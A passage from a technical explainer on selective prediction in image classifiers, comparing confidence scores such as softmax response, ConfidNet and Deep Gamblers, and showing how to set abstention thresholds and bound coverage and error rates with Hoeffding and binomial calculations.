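The Deep Gamblers columns help separate the effect of the training from the effect of the score. When both were scored by averaged softmax response, Deep Gamblers had a lower AURC than ordinary training on four of the six datasets. For networks trained with Deep Gamblers, the abstain class did worse than the averaged softmax response on every dataset except CAMELYON. This fits the SelectiveNet result, where the training helped and the learned score didn't. The comparison is imperfect because Jaeger and colleagues chose the payoff separately for each score and averaged only the softmax response over 50 runs.

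Training with hints failed for different reasons on different datasets. On CAMELYON, accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 94.0% for the ordinary classifier, so much of the problem was less accurate predictions. On SVHN, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 96.0% and 96.1%, but the confidence output had an AUROC of 87.4%, compared with 92.9% for the softmax response, a gap that a better classifier wouldn't have closed.

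Results on medical images are broadly similar. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores, including ConfidNet, on six datasets of images such as tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinal photographs. Errors could be detected better than chance on every dataset, with AUROCs above 0.75, but no score consistently beat the softmax response. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but did not consistently improve the ranking.

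This study is a weaker test of ConfidNet than of the other scores because Bernhardt and colleagues didn't fine-tune a copy of the backbone, the step that produced most of ConfidNet's gain on CIFAR images. Some of the datasets are also not ideal for measuring errors on familiar inputs. The breast ultrasound dataset has only 780 images, which leaves about 156 for testing, with roughly 40 errors among them. In the colon tissue dataset, the training and test images come from different clinical centres.

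In a broader and more recent comparison, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier applied 22 scores to convolutional networks trained in three ways: ordinary training with a ConfidNet head, training with hints, and Deep Gamblers. They also fine-tuned and tested pretrained vision transformers, a newer type of image network. For each setting, they identified the scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the best.

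On familiar inputs, scores based on class probabilities dominated these leading groups for both types of network. On the convolutional networks, the learned confidence outputs were also in the leading groups. The heads therefore did better here than in FD-Shifts, but they only matched the softmax response. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also chose dropout separately for each score, so two scores in the same group may come from different networks.

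In October 2026, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* still treated the softmax response as the standard baseline score for predicting a classifier's errors.

### Errors on unfamiliar inputs

FD-Shifts also tests three kinds of change in the data. Corruption degrades familiar images, for example with blur or noise. A sub-class shift introduces new varieties of a known class, such as tissue from another hospital. A new-class shift introduces objects that belong to none of the classes, so any class the network predicts is wrong.

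Learned scores that did better on familiar images often lost that advantage after a shift. On CAMELYON images from other hospitals, the AURC of the softmax response rose from 10.1 to 143, while the AURC of Deep Gamblers' abstain class, the best score on familiar tissue, rose from 4.08 to 218. ConfidNet still did better than the softmax response, with an AURC of 132. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ConfidNet and the abstain class both had an AURC of 88.8, which was better than the softmax response's 93.0 but worse than the averaged softmax response's 81.4.

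The hint method's strongest original results were on new classes, but they depended heavily on the training data. When a network trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on house numbers, the confidence output had an AUROC of 97.8%, compared with 95.8% for the softmax response. With a network trained on CIFAR-100, the confidence output had an AUROC of 74.8% and the softmax response 88.4%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sorted unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by how closely their images resembled the training images. They compared unfamiliar images only with familiar ones that the classifier got right, so flagging misclassified familiar images did not improve a score's results.

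| Inputs | Leading scores, convolutional networks | Leading scores, vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Class probabilities, learned confidence | Class probabilities |
| Unfamiliar, near | Size of the logits | Mixed |
| Unfamiliar, middle | Position relative to the classes, size of the logits | Reconstruction error |
| Unfamiliar, far | Position relative to the classes | Mostly features outside the usual directions |

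Position-based scores measure how closely the features line up with the typical features of a class, or how far they are from the boundary between classes. Reconstruction error measures how much is lost in rebuilding the features from the main patterns in the training features.

A confidence head that learned from mistakes on familiar images saw no unfamiliar ones in training, so it isn't surprising that these simpler scores detect unfamiliar images better. A designer who expects unfamiliar inputs may need a second score to screen them out.

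### Choosing a threshold

Once the designer has picked a score, the system needs a threshold above which it answers. The data used to choose the threshold should be new to both heads. The examples should also be independent of one another, because a thousand scans from a hundred patients are less informative than one scan from each of a thousand patients.

Suppose a hospital wants the software to answer 70% of its scans. The designer scores 1,000 held-out scans, sorts them and puts the threshold between the 700th and 701st. The true coverage on future scans will differ somewhat, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how much. For a fixed threshold and n independent inputs, the chance that the observed coverage is off by at least ε is at most

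2e^(−2nε²).

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)) = √(3.689/2,000) = 0.043.

With 95% certainty, the true coverage is within about 4.3 percentage points of 70%, or between 65.7% and 74.3%. Halving this margin would take four times as many scans, and reducing it to one point would take about 18,400.

The designer chose the threshold using the same 1,000 scans, but a related result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives the same margin for all possible thresholds at once. The designer can therefore choose any of them after seeing the scores.

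### Bounding the error rate

The coverage calculation doesn't use labels, so a head that outputs random numbers could meet the 70% target just as precisely, with the same error rate among the accepted scans as among the rest. The hospital can use the coverage bound to predict how much work its radiologists will have, but not how many errors there will be in the scans they don't review.

A bound on the selective risk requires labels for the accepted scans. If 14 of the 700 accepted answers are wrong, the observed risk is 2%. The hospital wants an upper limit, so a one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality is enough:

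0.02 + √(ln(1/0.05)/(2 × 700)) = 0.066.

This limit of 6.6% is loose because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, including rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 3.1%. Both calculations use a sample size of 700 rather than 1,000, so a stricter threshold leaves fewer answers for estimating the risk.

These limits assume that the designer fixed the threshold before looking at the errors. A designer who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the fewest errors is partly selecting for luck. A simple correction is to list the candidates in advance and divide the 5% among them. With ten candidates, each gets 0.5%, and the exact limit for 14 errors in 700 rises from 3.1% to 3.8%. All ten limits then hold at once with at least 95% certainty, so the designer can choose the threshold with the highest coverage whose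 limit is acceptable. Another option is to choose the threshold on one labelled set and calculate the limit on a second.

Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 without calibrating its scores, using an algorithm that Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2017. The algorithm searches for the threshold with the highest coverage that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with a chosen certainty. With a limit of 15%, the thresholds from the validation set worked reliably on ordinary test images.

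### When the data or the model change

In the same experiment, the error rate rose above the 15% limit as Jaeger and colleagues made the test images more corrupted, and the guarantees with the lowest certainty failed first. Both kinds of bound assume that the held-out inputs are a random sample of the inputs the system will receive. If a hospital buys a new scanner, bounds calculated from the old scanner's images don't apply to the new one, even if the hospital narrows the margins by collecting more of the old images.

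The hospital can monitor coverage on the new scanner immediately, because doing so requires no labels. A drop from 70% to 50% would be a clear warning. Stable coverage is much weaker evidence that the software is still working well, since it could accept the same share of scans and get more of them wrong.

The hospital won't discover this through routine use either, because the radiologists read the scans that the software rejects, so the new labels are for cases that don't count towards the selective risk. The hospital also has to send a random sample of accepted scans for review. If 299 of them contain no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate among accepted scans is below 1%.

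The threshold applies only to the version of the network it was chosen for. Retraining either head, changing the image preprocessing or switching to lower numerical precision can shift the scores. After any such change, the designer should score fresh held-out data, choose the threshold again and recalculate coverage and selective risk.
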